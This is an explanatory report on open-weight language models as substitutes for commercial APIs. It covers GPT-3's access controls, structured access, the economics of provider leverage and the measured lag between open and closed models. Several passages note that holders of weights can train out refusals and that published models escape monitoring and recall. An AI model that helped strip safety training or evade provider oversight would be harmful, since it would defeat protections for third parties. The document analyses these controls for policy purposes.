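# Open-weight language models as substitutes for commercial APIs, and the consequences for controlling access

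## The GPT-3 API and what downloadable weights change

A company that has trained a large language model can keep it on its own servers and answer requests for a fee, or it can publish the model's weights and let anyone run a copy. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their strongest models the first way, while the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI publish theirs. A company that answers requests can set rules about who uses its model and for what, but customers can avoid those rules by switching to a published model.

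A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, an algorithm runs vast amounts of text through the model and adjusts the weights until the model can predict and then generate text. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) explains this process for general readers. Anyone who has the weights and enough suitable hardware can load the weights onto it and run the model, which computes a continuation of a given text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time.

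An application programming interface (API) lets a customer's software send requests to a model on someone else's machines and receive the results. An API provider keeps its model's weights private and sells access through an API. An open-weight model has weights that the public can download, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. A host runs open-weight models, often trained by another company, and sells access to them, usually through its own API.

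### One request to GPT-3

OpenAI opened its API in June 2020 with GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. By March 2021, more than 300 applications used the API and the model produced about 4.5 billion words a day, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). Suppose one of those applications is a homework chatbot that answers questions about mathematics and refuses all others. OpenAI can control this application at seven points.

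The first is admission. The API launched as a private beta, and OpenAI limited access to customers and uses it had approved (OpenAI, 2020). It kept a waiting list until November 2021, when it let developers in supported countries sign up directly (OpenAI, 2021).

The helper's makers also had to submit the application to OpenAI for review before launch. They sent a form describing the main use, the end users, the limits on input and output length, and the safeguards, along with a video of the product at work that showed its response to at least one irrelevant or inappropriate input. OpenAI typically replied within two business days, sometimes with a refusal. Review was required once outputs reached more than five people, according to a forum reply to a developer posting as Cents. OpenAI cared most about how open-ended a product was. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) reports from the documentation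 of the time that a bot that kept to mathematics would probably pass, but that OpenAI was keen to keep developers from building a general chatbot.

When a pupil types a question, the helper's software places it in a template, after a few sample exchanges that show how GPT-3 should respond, and sends the whole text to OpenAI. OpenAI's servers check the account and count the request against its quota. GPT-3 then computes a continuation, and OpenAI returns it.

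The third control, the content filter, was weaker in GPT-3's early years than its name suggests. It classified text as safe, sensitive or unsafe, according to an OpenAI representative in *How does the content filter work?*, a thread on the company's forum. But developers had to call it separately and decide what to do with the label. The documentation only recommended withholding flagged text from end users, according to a reply in *Other languages and unsafe completions* to a user who had seen harmless Romanian text flagged. A careless developer could leave the filter out, though a reviewer might then have rejected the application.

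Logging is the fourth control and probably the one the others depend on most. Prompts and replies pass through OpenAI's machines, so OpenAI can inspect them. If the helper's makers drop the mathematics template after approval and offer a general chatbot, OpenAI can see the change in the prompts. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that OpenAI had detected and stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3, some for purposes the company had not expected, such as spam for dubious medical products. It doesn't estimate how many OpenAI missed, so the share caught is unknown. It also says that OpenAI had capped the length of outputs to hinder long misleading articles, but a pilot study found that the cap had little effect on violations.

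Price is the fifth. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI reveals the pricing plans for its API and it ain’t cheap*, the entry-level paid plan from October 2020 cost $100 a month for two million tokens, roughly 3,000 pages, plus eight cents for each additional thousand tokens. Charging for every token earns revenue and also deters bulk spam by making it cost money. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025), a study of what people need in order to use a released model, lists this deterrent among the benefits of charging by output.

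The sixth is control over the model. OpenAI decides which weights it uses to answer a request and can replace them without the customer installing anything. It did this with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained further to follow instructions, which developers overwhelmingly preferred to the original.

The last is termination. OpenAI said at launch that it would cut off uses such as harassment, spam, radicalization and astroturfing (faking grassroots support). If OpenAI cuts off the homework helper, the helper stops working that day, because its makers never had a copy of the model.

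### Why OpenAI sold access

OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2 in 2019 but offered its successor, GPT-3, through an API, and gave three reasons for doing so. First, selling access would help pay for research, safety work and policy work. Second, the models were so large and expensive to run that published weights would mostly benefit big companies, while an API would make the models available to small ones. Third, an API would let OpenAI respond to misuse. Since nobody could predict how people would use the models, OpenAI thought it safer to start with limited access and broaden it over time than to publish a model whose access it could not adjust if harmful applications appeared.

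The second reason has weakened the most since 2020. It supports offering the model as a service, but someone other than the developer can do that. A small firm that cannot afford the machines to run a published model can now buy access from a host. The third reason does require keeping the weights private, and nothing since 2020 has weakened its central premise that a developer cannot recall weights after publishing them.

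Toby Shevlane, then at Oxford, turned this third reason into a general theory. He defines structured access as a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user, built by technical and often bureaucratic means. It aims to prevent the user from using the system harmfully, whether on purpose or by accident, and from getting round the restrictions on use by modifying or reproducing the system. Shevlane calls measures for the first aim use controls, and measures for the second modification and reproduction controls. Use controls depend on modification and reproduction controls, because if a developer trains a model to refuse certain requests, a user who holds the weights can train the refusals out.

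Shevlane argues in *Sharing Powerful AI Models* that a developer cannot publish most of a model and hold back only the dangerous part, because no such part exists. Users either know too little to run the model at all or know enough to run it for any purpose. He gives the example of DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Its makers worried about offensive outputs, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text, but users could find substitutes for that code online. An API lets people use a model without giving them the information they would need to copy it. It also lets the developer change its mind, which Shevlane presents as a partial remedy for the "Collingridge dilemma", the idea that by the time a technology's effects are clear, they are already irreversible.

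Shevlane himself raises the objection that this concentrates power in the developer, a company with a product to sell. He replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access, and that publishing a model lets each user use it but gives them no say over how others do. Both points seem right, but no outside body set the rules for GPT-3, and OpenAI alone decided which applications to permit.

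### What a download removes

*Beyond Release* distinguishes three ways to run an open-weight model. A customer can run it on its own hardware, run it on machines rented from a cloud company, or pay a host to handle everything. The table compares GPT-3 in 2020 with the first and last of these.

| Control | GPT-3 through OpenAI | Weights on the customer's own machines | Open-weight model through a host |
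|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | OpenAI approves customers | Anyone can download | The host decides whom to serve |
| Review before launch | OpenAI reviews each application | None | Only if the host chooses to review |
| Filters | OpenAI supplies one; the developer applies it | Only what the user installs | The host can filter by default |
| Logging | OpenAI can inspect every request | Nobody outside sees requests | The host can inspect requests |
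| Price | OpenAI sets it | Hardware and electricity | The host sets it |
| Changes to the model | OpenAI makes them | The user makes them, or declines them | The host chooses the version |
| Termination | OpenAI can end access | Impossible | The host can close the account |

When a model runs on the customer's own machines, the developer loses all seven controls, but two things soften this. First, any refusals that the developer trained into the model come with the weights, and many users will lack the skill or the wish to remove them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) make this point in the *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, but worry about the motivated few who can undo safety training with further training. Second, large models need expensive hardware. Solaiman and colleagues calculated that Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, needs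 at least eight NVIDIA H100 chips even in a compressed form, or about $200,000 before the cost of servers. That keeps out most individuals, whatever their intentions, but not well-funded users who intend harm. Much smaller models also run on a personal computer.

The developer cannot repair a published model the way OpenAI could repair GPT-3. It can release a better version, but users may ignore it. A model hub such as Hugging Face, where people download weights, can remove a model. Bengio and colleagues regard removal as a real barrier to casual misuse, but it does not affect copies that people have already made.

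When a company hosts an open-weight model, most of the controls remain, but the host applies them instead of the developer. Microsoft applies default safety filters to nearly every model it hosts (*Default safety policies*). When it added DeepSeek's R1 to its cloud service, it turned on content filtering and let customers opt out (*DeepSeek R1 is now available on Azure AI Foundry*). Databricks, a data company that hosts Moonshot's Kimi models, forbids its customers to use them to build competing models. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern models while they run, treats such rules as a second layer on top of the developer's own. For instance, Google's cloud platform keeps prompts and replies for certain Anthropic models for 60 days, regardless of Anthropic's own retention policy. The developer of an open-weight model has few controls of its own, and when the model runs on a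 private machine, neither the developer's controls nor a host's apply. *Beyond Training* finds no shared means of monitoring models on private machines.

The developer's only remaining control is the licence, which it can enforce only against people it can find and sue. Moonshot AI's licence for *Kimi-K3* lets anyone download, modify and resell the model free of charge. But a company that sells access to models and has, with its affiliates, more than $20 million in yearly revenue must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using it commercially. Purely internal use is exempt. These terms protect Moonshot's income. The licence's only restriction on conduct is that users must obey the applicable law, and it has no list of forbidden content like OpenAI's.

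### From fully closed to fully open

Between a secret model and a fully public one lie several intermediate positions. Bengio and colleagues arrange them in seven steps, by how much outsiders can do:

1. Outsiders cannot use the model at all, as with Google's Flamingo.
2. They can use it only through a finished product, as with the image generator Midjourney.
3. They can send it requests through an API, as with Anthropic's Claude 4.
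4. They can also fine-tune it through the API, which means training it further on their own examples while the weights stay with the provider. OpenAI allows this for GPT-5.
5. They can download the weights, as with Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1.
6. They can download weights, data and code under a licence that restricts use, as with BLOOM, from the BigScience research project.
7. They can download all of this and do as they like with it.

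The large break for control comes between the fourth step and the fifth, where a copy leaves the developer's hands.

People often loosely call everything from the fifth step on "open source". Open-source software normally comes with a licence that places few conditions on its users, and an open-source model should come with enough code and information for outsiders to study how its developer made it. Meta's Llama models meet neither condition. Willison (2026) notes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that Moonshot consistently writes "open weight" instead. The weights are usually enough for a customer who only wants to leave an API provider, but the missing data and code matter more to someone who wants to know what went into the model.

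Five releases mark the way from GPT-3 to the present:

- **June 2020.** OpenAI opens its API and keeps the weights of GPT-3 private.
- **June 2021.** EleutherAI, a group of volunteer researchers, publishes GPT-J, with six billion weights.
- **February 2022.** The same group publishes GPT-NeoX-20B, with 20 billion weights, under a permissive licence. EleutherAI (2022) believed it to be the largest public model of its kind, though it trailed the biggest GPT-3 model in the group's own tests. A commercial host, GooseAI, offered it too.
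- **January 2025.** DeepSeek publishes R1, which matches OpenAI's o1 on a number of benchmarks.
- **July 2026.** Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, 140 times as many as GPT-NeoX-20B. It sold access through its own API first, and within three days demand had outrun its computing capacity and it stopped taking new subscriptions. When the weights came out on 27 July, seven hosts were already selling access, most of them at Moonshot's own price.

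## How a substitute weakens a provider's hold on its customers

An API provider can enforce its rules only on people who keep using its API. How strict it can be and how much it can charge therefore depend on what its customers would get by leaving.

### The most a customer will put up with

Suppose a customer is choosing between A, a closed model behind an API, and O, the best open-weight alternative. Let v be what a model is worth to the customer over a month, and p what it costs to use. For an open-weight model, p is a host's fee or the cost of running the model on the customer's own machines. Jamison and Yu (2026) measure this cost the same way in *Competing for the Future of AI*.

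Let r be the burden of the provider's rules, meaning the most the customer would pay to be free of them. It covers refused requests, delays while the provider reviews a product, unease about logging, and the risk of losing access. Let s be the switching cost. The customer stays if

vA − pA − r ≥ vO − pO − s

and the heaviest burden it will bear is

r* = (vA − vO) + (pO − pA) + s.

A provider can impose stricter rules if its model is better, it charges less, or switching is expensive. The numbers in this table are invented for illustration.

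| Situation | vA | pA | vO | pO | s | r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak substitute | 100 | 30 | 60 | 10 | 15 | 35 |
| Better substitute, easier switch | 100 | 30 | 85 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| The same, after the provider cuts its price | 100 | 20 | 85 | 10 | 5 | 10 |

With the weak substitute, the customer gets a benefit of 70 from the API before counting the rules and would get 35 by leaving, so it accepts rules that reduce its benefit by up to 35. Without an open model, its only alternative would be to go without, and it would accept a reduction of up to 70. Once the substitute improves and switching gets easier, the customer will leave over any rule that bothers it. If the provider then cuts its price by 10, the customer will accept rules that reduce its benefit by up to 10.

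The price plus the burden of the rules, pA + r, cannot exceed vA − vO + pO + s, which is 65 with the weak substitute and 30 with the better one. Within that limit, the provider can choose a higher price, heavier rules, or some of each. If serving this customer costs the provider 15, it must charge at least that much to avoid a loss, so the better substitute reduces the heaviest rules it can impose from 50 to 15. This matters most for rules that protect outsiders, because the customer pays nothing extra for them and the provider has to fund them from its margin.

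A substitute can weaken a provider's hold on its customers even if none of them switch to it. *Token Economics for LLM Agents*, a 2026 survey, cites industry reports that DeepSeek had "anchored" API prices within China since early 2025, even for users who never switched, and attributes this to the credibility of the threat to leave. The same threat should also weaken providers' rules, but probably less visibly. A provider can quietly give one large customer a discount, but an exemption from a safety rule is harder to grant and defend.

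A provider's leverage also varies by customer. *State of AI* (2026), a study of usage on the model marketplace OpenRouter, found that demand responds only weakly to price and concluded that closed providers keep their pricing power in critical applications. For those customers, vA − vO or s is still large. Part of s comes from technical details that a customer must adapt before switching, such as a provider's own format for letting a model call other software. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) argues that such complements, along with proprietary data and customer relationships, matter more to investors than a model's leaderboard rank. A provider whose quality lead is shrinking can therefore recover some leverage by making it harder for customers to switch.

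### Who wants the rules and who leaves

For some customers, r is negative. A bank or school may want a provider that forbids certain outputs, because it wants a safe brand or someone to share the blame when things go wrong. If the rules are worth 10 to the bank, it stays in the table's second situation by a margin of 10.

This helps the provider less if the bank can get the same protection elsewhere. The bank can easily replace a filter, since hosts such as Microsoft supply one by default with open-weight models. Legal cover is harder to replace, but the bank may end up paying for it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) shows in a mathematical model that if a regulator moves part of the liability for accidents from customers to the provider, the provider recovers the cost through higher fees, and its safety spending and profits stay the same.

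Customers whose product the rules forbid are at the other extreme. For them r can exceed the API's entire value, so they leave as soon as any usable open model appears, even the weak one in the table. They may be novelists writing explicit fiction, security firms that need working malware to test their defences, or criminals who need it for attacks. The customers who leave are therefore not a random sample. A provider that counts violations on its own servers may record fewer of them when some have only moved elsewhere. Even if few customers leave, that is weak evidence that the rules still prevent harm, because those few may be the ones the rules were meant to stop.

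Many API customers are developers who pass the provider's rules on to their own users. A pupil using the homework helper from the GPT-3 example never reads OpenAI's policy but runs into the helper's refusals. The burden on the developer is mostly the revenue it loses when users dislike the result. If every competing app runs on the same API, users have no better alternative and the burden is small. Once a competitor builds on open weights, users can leave and the burden r rises, although the provider has changed nothing. Open models thus both lower the burden a developer will accept and raise the burden that a given rule imposes. In 2021, the makers of AI Dungeon, a storytelling game built on GPT-3, had to weigh their players' anger against OpenAI's rules.

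Competition between apps can also promote safety if users punish accidents. Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. In the model, competition generally leads such firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit.

### A rival API has rules of its own

A customer can also leave for another closed provider. If that rival's rules impose a burden rR, the limit becomes

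r* = (vA − vR) + (pR − pA) + rR + s.

Suppose the rival's model is worth 95 to the customer, costs 30 to use and 5 to switch to, and comes with rules that reduce its value by 20. Then r* is 30, so the provider can impose rules that reduce its own model's value by up to 30 without losing the customer. The improved open model in the table was worth only 85, but with that model available the provider couldn't impose any rules without losing the customer.

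A rule that two closed providers both impose doesn't affect a customer's choice between them. Competition among closed providers pushes prices down, and a provider that is unusually strict risks losing customers, but there is little pressure on the rules they share. If a government tightened the rules of every closed provider at once, customers would have no new reason to switch from one to another. Some would still switch to open-weight models, where they would face the host's rules, or none if they ran the model on their own machines.

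### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman described the general form of this problem in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People unhappy with a firm, a party or a state can leave (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). Loyalty keeps some of them there long enough to complain. A complaint has force because the person making it could leave, but people who have left no longer complain.

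Hirschman's starting point was the Nigerian railways, which performed badly even though trucks competed with them. The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman* recounts that the businesses most likely to protest had quickly moved their cargo to trucks, and that the managers of the subsidised state railway didn't much mind losing the revenue. Hirschman wrote, in a passage reprinted in the journal The Social Contract (1994), that the exit of the most quality-conscious customers "fatally weakened" voice, his term for protest.

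Something similar could happen with content rules. The developers who find a rule foolish have the most reason both to argue against it and to leave. If they leave, the provider hears fewer objections and may keep a clumsy rule for everyone who stays. The threat of exit therefore loosens rules, but actual exit can leave them unchanged or even make them stricter. Which effect is stronger depends on how much the provider needs the revenue. The provider may even be relieved to see these developers go. Washington Monthly quotes Hirschman's remark that a "lazy monopoly" may want to offer its most uncomfortable critics a way out.

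The parallel is limited because Hirschman, as quoted by the blogger Seliger, tied the rapid exit of quality-conscious customers to substitutes that are better and more expensive. Private schools fit that description, but most open-weight models are cheaper and somewhat weaker than their closed rivals. The first customers to leave an API are therefore more likely to be those who care about price or freedom from rules. Those who care most about quality tend to stay and keep complaining about it.

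### Hold-up

Economists call it hold-up when one party makes an investment that is worth much less outside a particular relationship, and the other party can then demand better terms. A developer that has spent months fitting its prompts, tests and tools to one API is exposed to this. The provider can raise the price or tighten the rules, and a developer that was otherwise indifferent between providers will stay until the total loss exceeds s, the cost of switching. A developer that foresees this will invest less or look for protection first.

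Protection against dependence on a supplier can be worth a lot of money. The US Army turned down a bid that was $3.6 billion lower for its new assault aircraft, a program worth nearly $70 billion, and chose a company that gave it full access to the technical data needed for maintenance. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares that data to model weights and suggests that open models could strengthen the government's position in negotiations with closed providers, even when it ends up buying from one.

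Downloaded weights offer similar protection, but they don't end dependence on other companies. Lee, Li and Widder (2026), in *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*, studied 7,681 accepted code changes to llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models on one's own machines. About 800 concerned NVIDIA's hardware, nearly twice as many as concerned Apple's, which came second. In February 2026 the project's founding team joined Hugging Face. A customer who moves from an API to llama.cpp still relies on these companies for updates and for support of new models, but the companies cannot switch off the copy the customer already has.

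Providers can also suffer hold-up. A provider pays for safety training before it negotiates fees, and customers can then capture part of the training's value by bargaining the fees down.

### Safety that customers want

In Tsoy's model, one provider sells a language model to several competing firms. The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each firm over a fee. The firms can add safety training of their own before they compete for consumers. Accidents cost the firms money but do not directly cost the provider anything, so the provider earns from safety only through the fee. Since it captures only part of the gain, it may invest less in safety than would be best for the industry.

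Tsoy then gives the firms an open-weight model as an alternative. Fees fall, but the provider's investment in safety stays the same. To see why, let G(n) be a firm's gain from the provider's model after n units of safety training, and GO its gain from the open model. Above the cost of running the model, the provider's fee is proportional to

φ × (G(n) − GO)

where φ is its bargaining power. A better open model raises GO and lowers the fee, but one more unit of safety still adds just as much to the fee as before. The same holds when the alternative is another closed provider.

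This is less reassuring than it first seems, because it holds only while the provider can cover its costs. In a variant with flat subscription fees, where an entrant threatens to offer an equally safe service, the provider makes a profit only if the number of customers multiplied by φ is greater than one. If φ is one half, it needs at least three customers. Firms that actually move to the open model also tend to end up with less safety training in total, because they lose the training the provider did for all its customers at once.

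The largest limit of Tsoy's result is that it assumes extra safety training never makes a language model less useful and leaves out catastrophic risks. The result therefore covers only safety that customers want, where r is negative. For a rule that customers would pay to escape, the leverage inequality gives the opposite conclusion, that a better substitute leaves the provider less room to impose it.

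### Switching costs that grow with use

The inequality takes s as given, but a provider can influence s. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models this over two periods. In the first period, an established developer sets a fee and decides how open to be, anywhere from good documentation to downloadable weights. A customer adapts the model for its own users and learns through use to adapt it more cheaply. In the second period, an entrant offers a competing model at a low fee. The customer's experience does not carry over to the entrant's model, but anything the first developer published helps the customer switch.

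Xu and colleagues assume that the two models are equally capable, and in the second period they cost the same, so only the cost of adapting them matters. The customer stays if

k × Q1 ≥ η1

where k is the strength of learning, Q1 is how much the customer used and adapted the model in the first period, and η1 is how open the developer was. The developer has three possible strategies. Under "Harvest" it charges a high fee, opens fully and lets the customer go. Under "Defend" it keeps the high fee but restricts openness so that the customer stays. Under "Dominate" it charges a low fee to encourage use, which builds up enough experience to keep the customer despite greater openness. One of the paper's illustrative sets of parameters, with openness capped at 1.5, gives these results:

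| Strength of learning | Strategy | First-period fee | Openness | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | Leaves |
| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | Stays |
| 0.25 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.29 | Stays |

A low price can thus give a provider future leverage as well as present goodwill. Strict early rules would probably reduce both, because they discourage the use that creates experience.

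In the model, forcing developers to be open can also backfire. If a government requires full openness, a developer that would have chosen "Dominate" can no longer keep its customer, so it raises its fee while it can. Xu and colleagues call the result an "openness trap" when this early loss outweighs the later gain from easier switching. With the parameters in the table, the trap occurs only in the top few per cent of the range of learning they consider, and it can disappear if experience carries over between models. They also leave out independent hosts, which is a serious omission for open-weight models because a host can compete with the developer to sell the developer's own model, as hosts did with Kimi K3.

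### Why anyone supplies the substitute

The value of the open alternative, vO, depends on companies deciding to give away expensive models. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a developer that shares revenue with a specialist who adapts its model. In this setup, the better the initial model, the more the developer generally prefers to keep it closed, because it can earn enough without the specialist's improvements. The specialist has no rival model to turn to, so the result does not depend on competition.

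Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, finds a similar pattern in actual releases. A developer whose model leads the best open model by 10 points on a 100-point benchmark is 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to publish it. Habibi's theory also implies that a company with a large lead may profit from slowing open rivals down. Leading companies' arguments for restricting open models therefore deserve close scrutiny, though they may still be correct.

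Jamison and Yu study why companies publish their models. Using data from Hugging Face, they estimate that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. They argue that developers accept the shortfall because they expect to learn from the people who build on their models, which should improve the next generation. But they set the costs of openness to fit the choices companies made, so the estimate indicates how large the future gains must be if those choices were sensible. The companies may instead have been too optimistic about those gains.

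If so, the supply of new open models could shrink. Meta published the weights of its Llama models through 2025, but in April 2026 it released Muse Spark without publishing its weights, as Xu and colleagues note. Customers could still switch to the open models already published, but switching would become less attractive as closed models improved.

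## How close open models have come to closed ones

When EleutherAI published GPT-NeoX-20B in early 2022, it compared the model with the ones OpenAI was selling.

### GPT-NeoX-20B against GPT-3

OpenAI offered GPT-3 in four sizes: Ada, Babbage, Curie and DaVinci. It had not confirmed how large they were, so Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *GPT-NeoX-20B*, used an outside estimate of 6.7 billion weights for Curie and 175 billion for DaVinci. They put the same questions to OpenAI's models, through its API, and to their own. On multiple-choice questions, their testing program counts the answer to which a model assigns the highest probability as the model's choice. This method needs an API that returns probabilities, which OpenAI's did. Black and colleagues had to leave out another model, T0, because its API did not.

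On language tasks, such as finishing a passage or answering questions about one, GPT-NeoX-20B scored roughly where a line drawn between Curie and DaVinci would predict for a model of its size. On a logarithmic scale, which researchers usually use for model size, 20 billion weights is about a third of the way from Curie to DaVinci, so its scores were closer to Curie's.

GPT-NeoX-20B did relatively better in science and mathematics. It and the smaller GPT-J consistently beat the GPT-3 models at arithmetic, and GPT-J, with about a thirtieth of DaVinci's weights, matched it on a set of competition problems. Black and colleagues suspected that this was because the training data mixed scientific papers, mathematics and code with ordinary web pages. They also warned against reading too much into the arithmetic scores, because other researchers had found that GPT-J did best on sums that appeared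 often in its training data.

Black and colleagues could not afford to test GPT-3 systematically with worked examples in the prompt, which is how the homework helper would have used it. GPT-NeoX-20B gained about six percentage points from five such examples, while a 13-billion-weight FairSeq model gained less than two, so the missing tests might have favoured EleutherAI's model. The group also skipped coding tests because of their difficulty and cost.

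A company that paid for Curie to sort customer emails or tag scientific abstracts could probably have switched to EleutherAI's model without losing much, if it had two high-end gaming cards or one workstation card to run it on. A homework helper could have switched too, although neither model was very good at mathematics. A customer who relied on DaVinci for fluent prose would have lost quality. A customer who used InstructGPT would have too, because EleutherAI had not trained its model further to follow instructions.

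### Measuring the lag

The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. The simplest way to measure it is to take an open model's score, find the first closed model that scored as high, and count the days between them. Raschka (2026) did this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using the Progress Index, a scale from the testing company Artificial Analysis that allows comparisons over time. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared. Measuring the lag on a release day therefore makes open models look slightly closer to closed ones than they are over time.

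Matching dates also doesn't show how far ahead the best closed model is. In June 2026, GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's separate Intelligence Index. The blogger yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that this matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60. However, a customer may not be using the best closed model. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same index in October.

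Any single benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) eventually becomes too easy to separate good models from better ones, so composite indices combine many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, took the best open model available and looked for the latest date on which the best closed model was not clearly ahead of it. On average, that date was four months earlier.

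That figure depends heavily on how Epoch defined "clearly". Epoch recalculated the scores many times from resampled benchmark results and treated the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch required the open model's actual score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April, between GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). But its margin of error ran from 148 to 159, which included the score of GPT-5.5, released three days later.

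The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), borrows a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. Some of its tests are private, so developers are unlikely to have trained on them. *How far behind are open models?* calculates separate lags for eight private benchmarks and nine public ones. CAISI's latest report on an open model's overall ability is its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026); a later test of Kimi K3, run jointly with the UK's AI Security Institute, covered only hacking.

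Two other methods measure something closer to everyday use. The evaluation group METR estimates the longest task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data to compare open and closed models. The other method is blind comparison, in which users type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one. Their votes are then used to rank the models. According to Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, Kimi K3 came first in one such ranking, for web page code. Users can easily see whether a page looks right, but they may not notice that its code is fragile.

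| Source | Method | Open model | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Index, matched by date | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Index, matched by date | Amazon Ergo, the leading US open model | Claude Fable 5 | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Composite index | The best on each day | The best at an earlier date | 4 months |
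| CAISI, July 2026 | Public and private tests | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | Public and private tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5 | 8 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks only | Several | Several | 8–10 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task | Several | Several | 4.4 months |
| Interconnects, July 2026 | Blind preference, web-page code | Kimi K3 | All in the ranking | None |

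The lag between open and closed models shows little sign of a steady trend. Raschka put the lag on release day at 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek R1, 95 for Kimi K3, 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 175 for Amazon Ergo. Epoch's average was three months for the period from January 2023 to October 2025, slightly less than in 2026. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026), a blog post published in June by the company Doubleword, got its title by extending a trend line on one benchmark until the lag reached zero. Doubleword did not believe the forecast, because the average lag over 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. Raschka, using a different measure, found a lag of 93 days on 3 December 2026.

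### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of benchmarks. On those DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about two months behind the leading US models. CAISI, which chose its benchmarks before seeing any results, put it eight months behind. Across the 35 benchmark results that Moonshot published for Kimi K3, the blogger scaling01 (*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026) counted 30 wins over Claude Opus 4.8, 19 over GPT-5.6 Sol and 12 over Claude Fable 5. Closed-model developers also choose what to report, but Epoch suspects that open-model developers train more aggressively towards public benchmarks.

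CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit that suspicion. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of real software bugs, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite a command-line tool in another programming language, they scored 42% and 78%. The comparison is imperfect because the two tests involve different work, and Claude Opus 4.8 also fell 17 points short of GPT-5.5 on PortBench. Still, *How far behind are open models?* found an average lag of only four to six months on public benchmarks, about half the lag on private ones. A customer's own work resembles a private test because no developer has trained a model on it, so the longer estimates are probably the better guide for a customer with unusual tasks.

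Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, may also make open models look closer to closed ones than they are. A model trained this way could imitate a closed model on common requests without acquiring all of its skill. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers distillation as a possible reason for that model's uneven abilities. The unevenness is weak evidence of distillation, though, because training aimed at public benchmarks would also produce it.

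Laboratories also do not release every model they have. Raschka compares open models only with closed models on public sale, and Epoch can score a model only if it has enough public benchmark results. CAISI did test Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted to selected organisations, and it scored 80% on PortBench against 61% for Opus 4.8. Most of the lags in the table are therefore too short for a government that wants to know how far public models trail the best laboratories, though a customer deciding where to buy can ignore models it cannot buy access to.

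Open models may also be weaker at long tasks they carry out as agents, without help, because small differences in reliability add up over many steps. If a single error ruins the job, a model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time completes a 100-step task about 90% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99.5% of the time completes it about 61% of the time. The evidence that open models do worse on long tasks is mixed. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute found a somewhat longer lag on long hacking exercises than on narrow ones. But Mozilla's estimate of a 4.4-month lag in task length is close to Epoch's estimate of four months for general ability.

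Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed US ones by seven months on average since 2023. People sometimes treat the gap between the two countries as the gap between open and closed models, but Epoch AI's comparison includes closed Chinese models such as Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max and leaves out how American open models such as Amazon Ergo compare with American closed ones.

### When an open model is good enough

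The lag at the frontier does not determine vA − vO, the difference in worth to a particular customer. CAISI's formula shows why. In its May results, GPT-5.5 scored 460 points above DeepSeek V4 Pro, and on CAISI's scale every 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5's odds are therefore about 14 times as high, whatever the task. What that means in practice depends on how hard the task is:

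| V4 Pro's chance of solving the task | GPT-5.5's chance |
|---|---|
| 5% | 43% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 90% | 99.2% |
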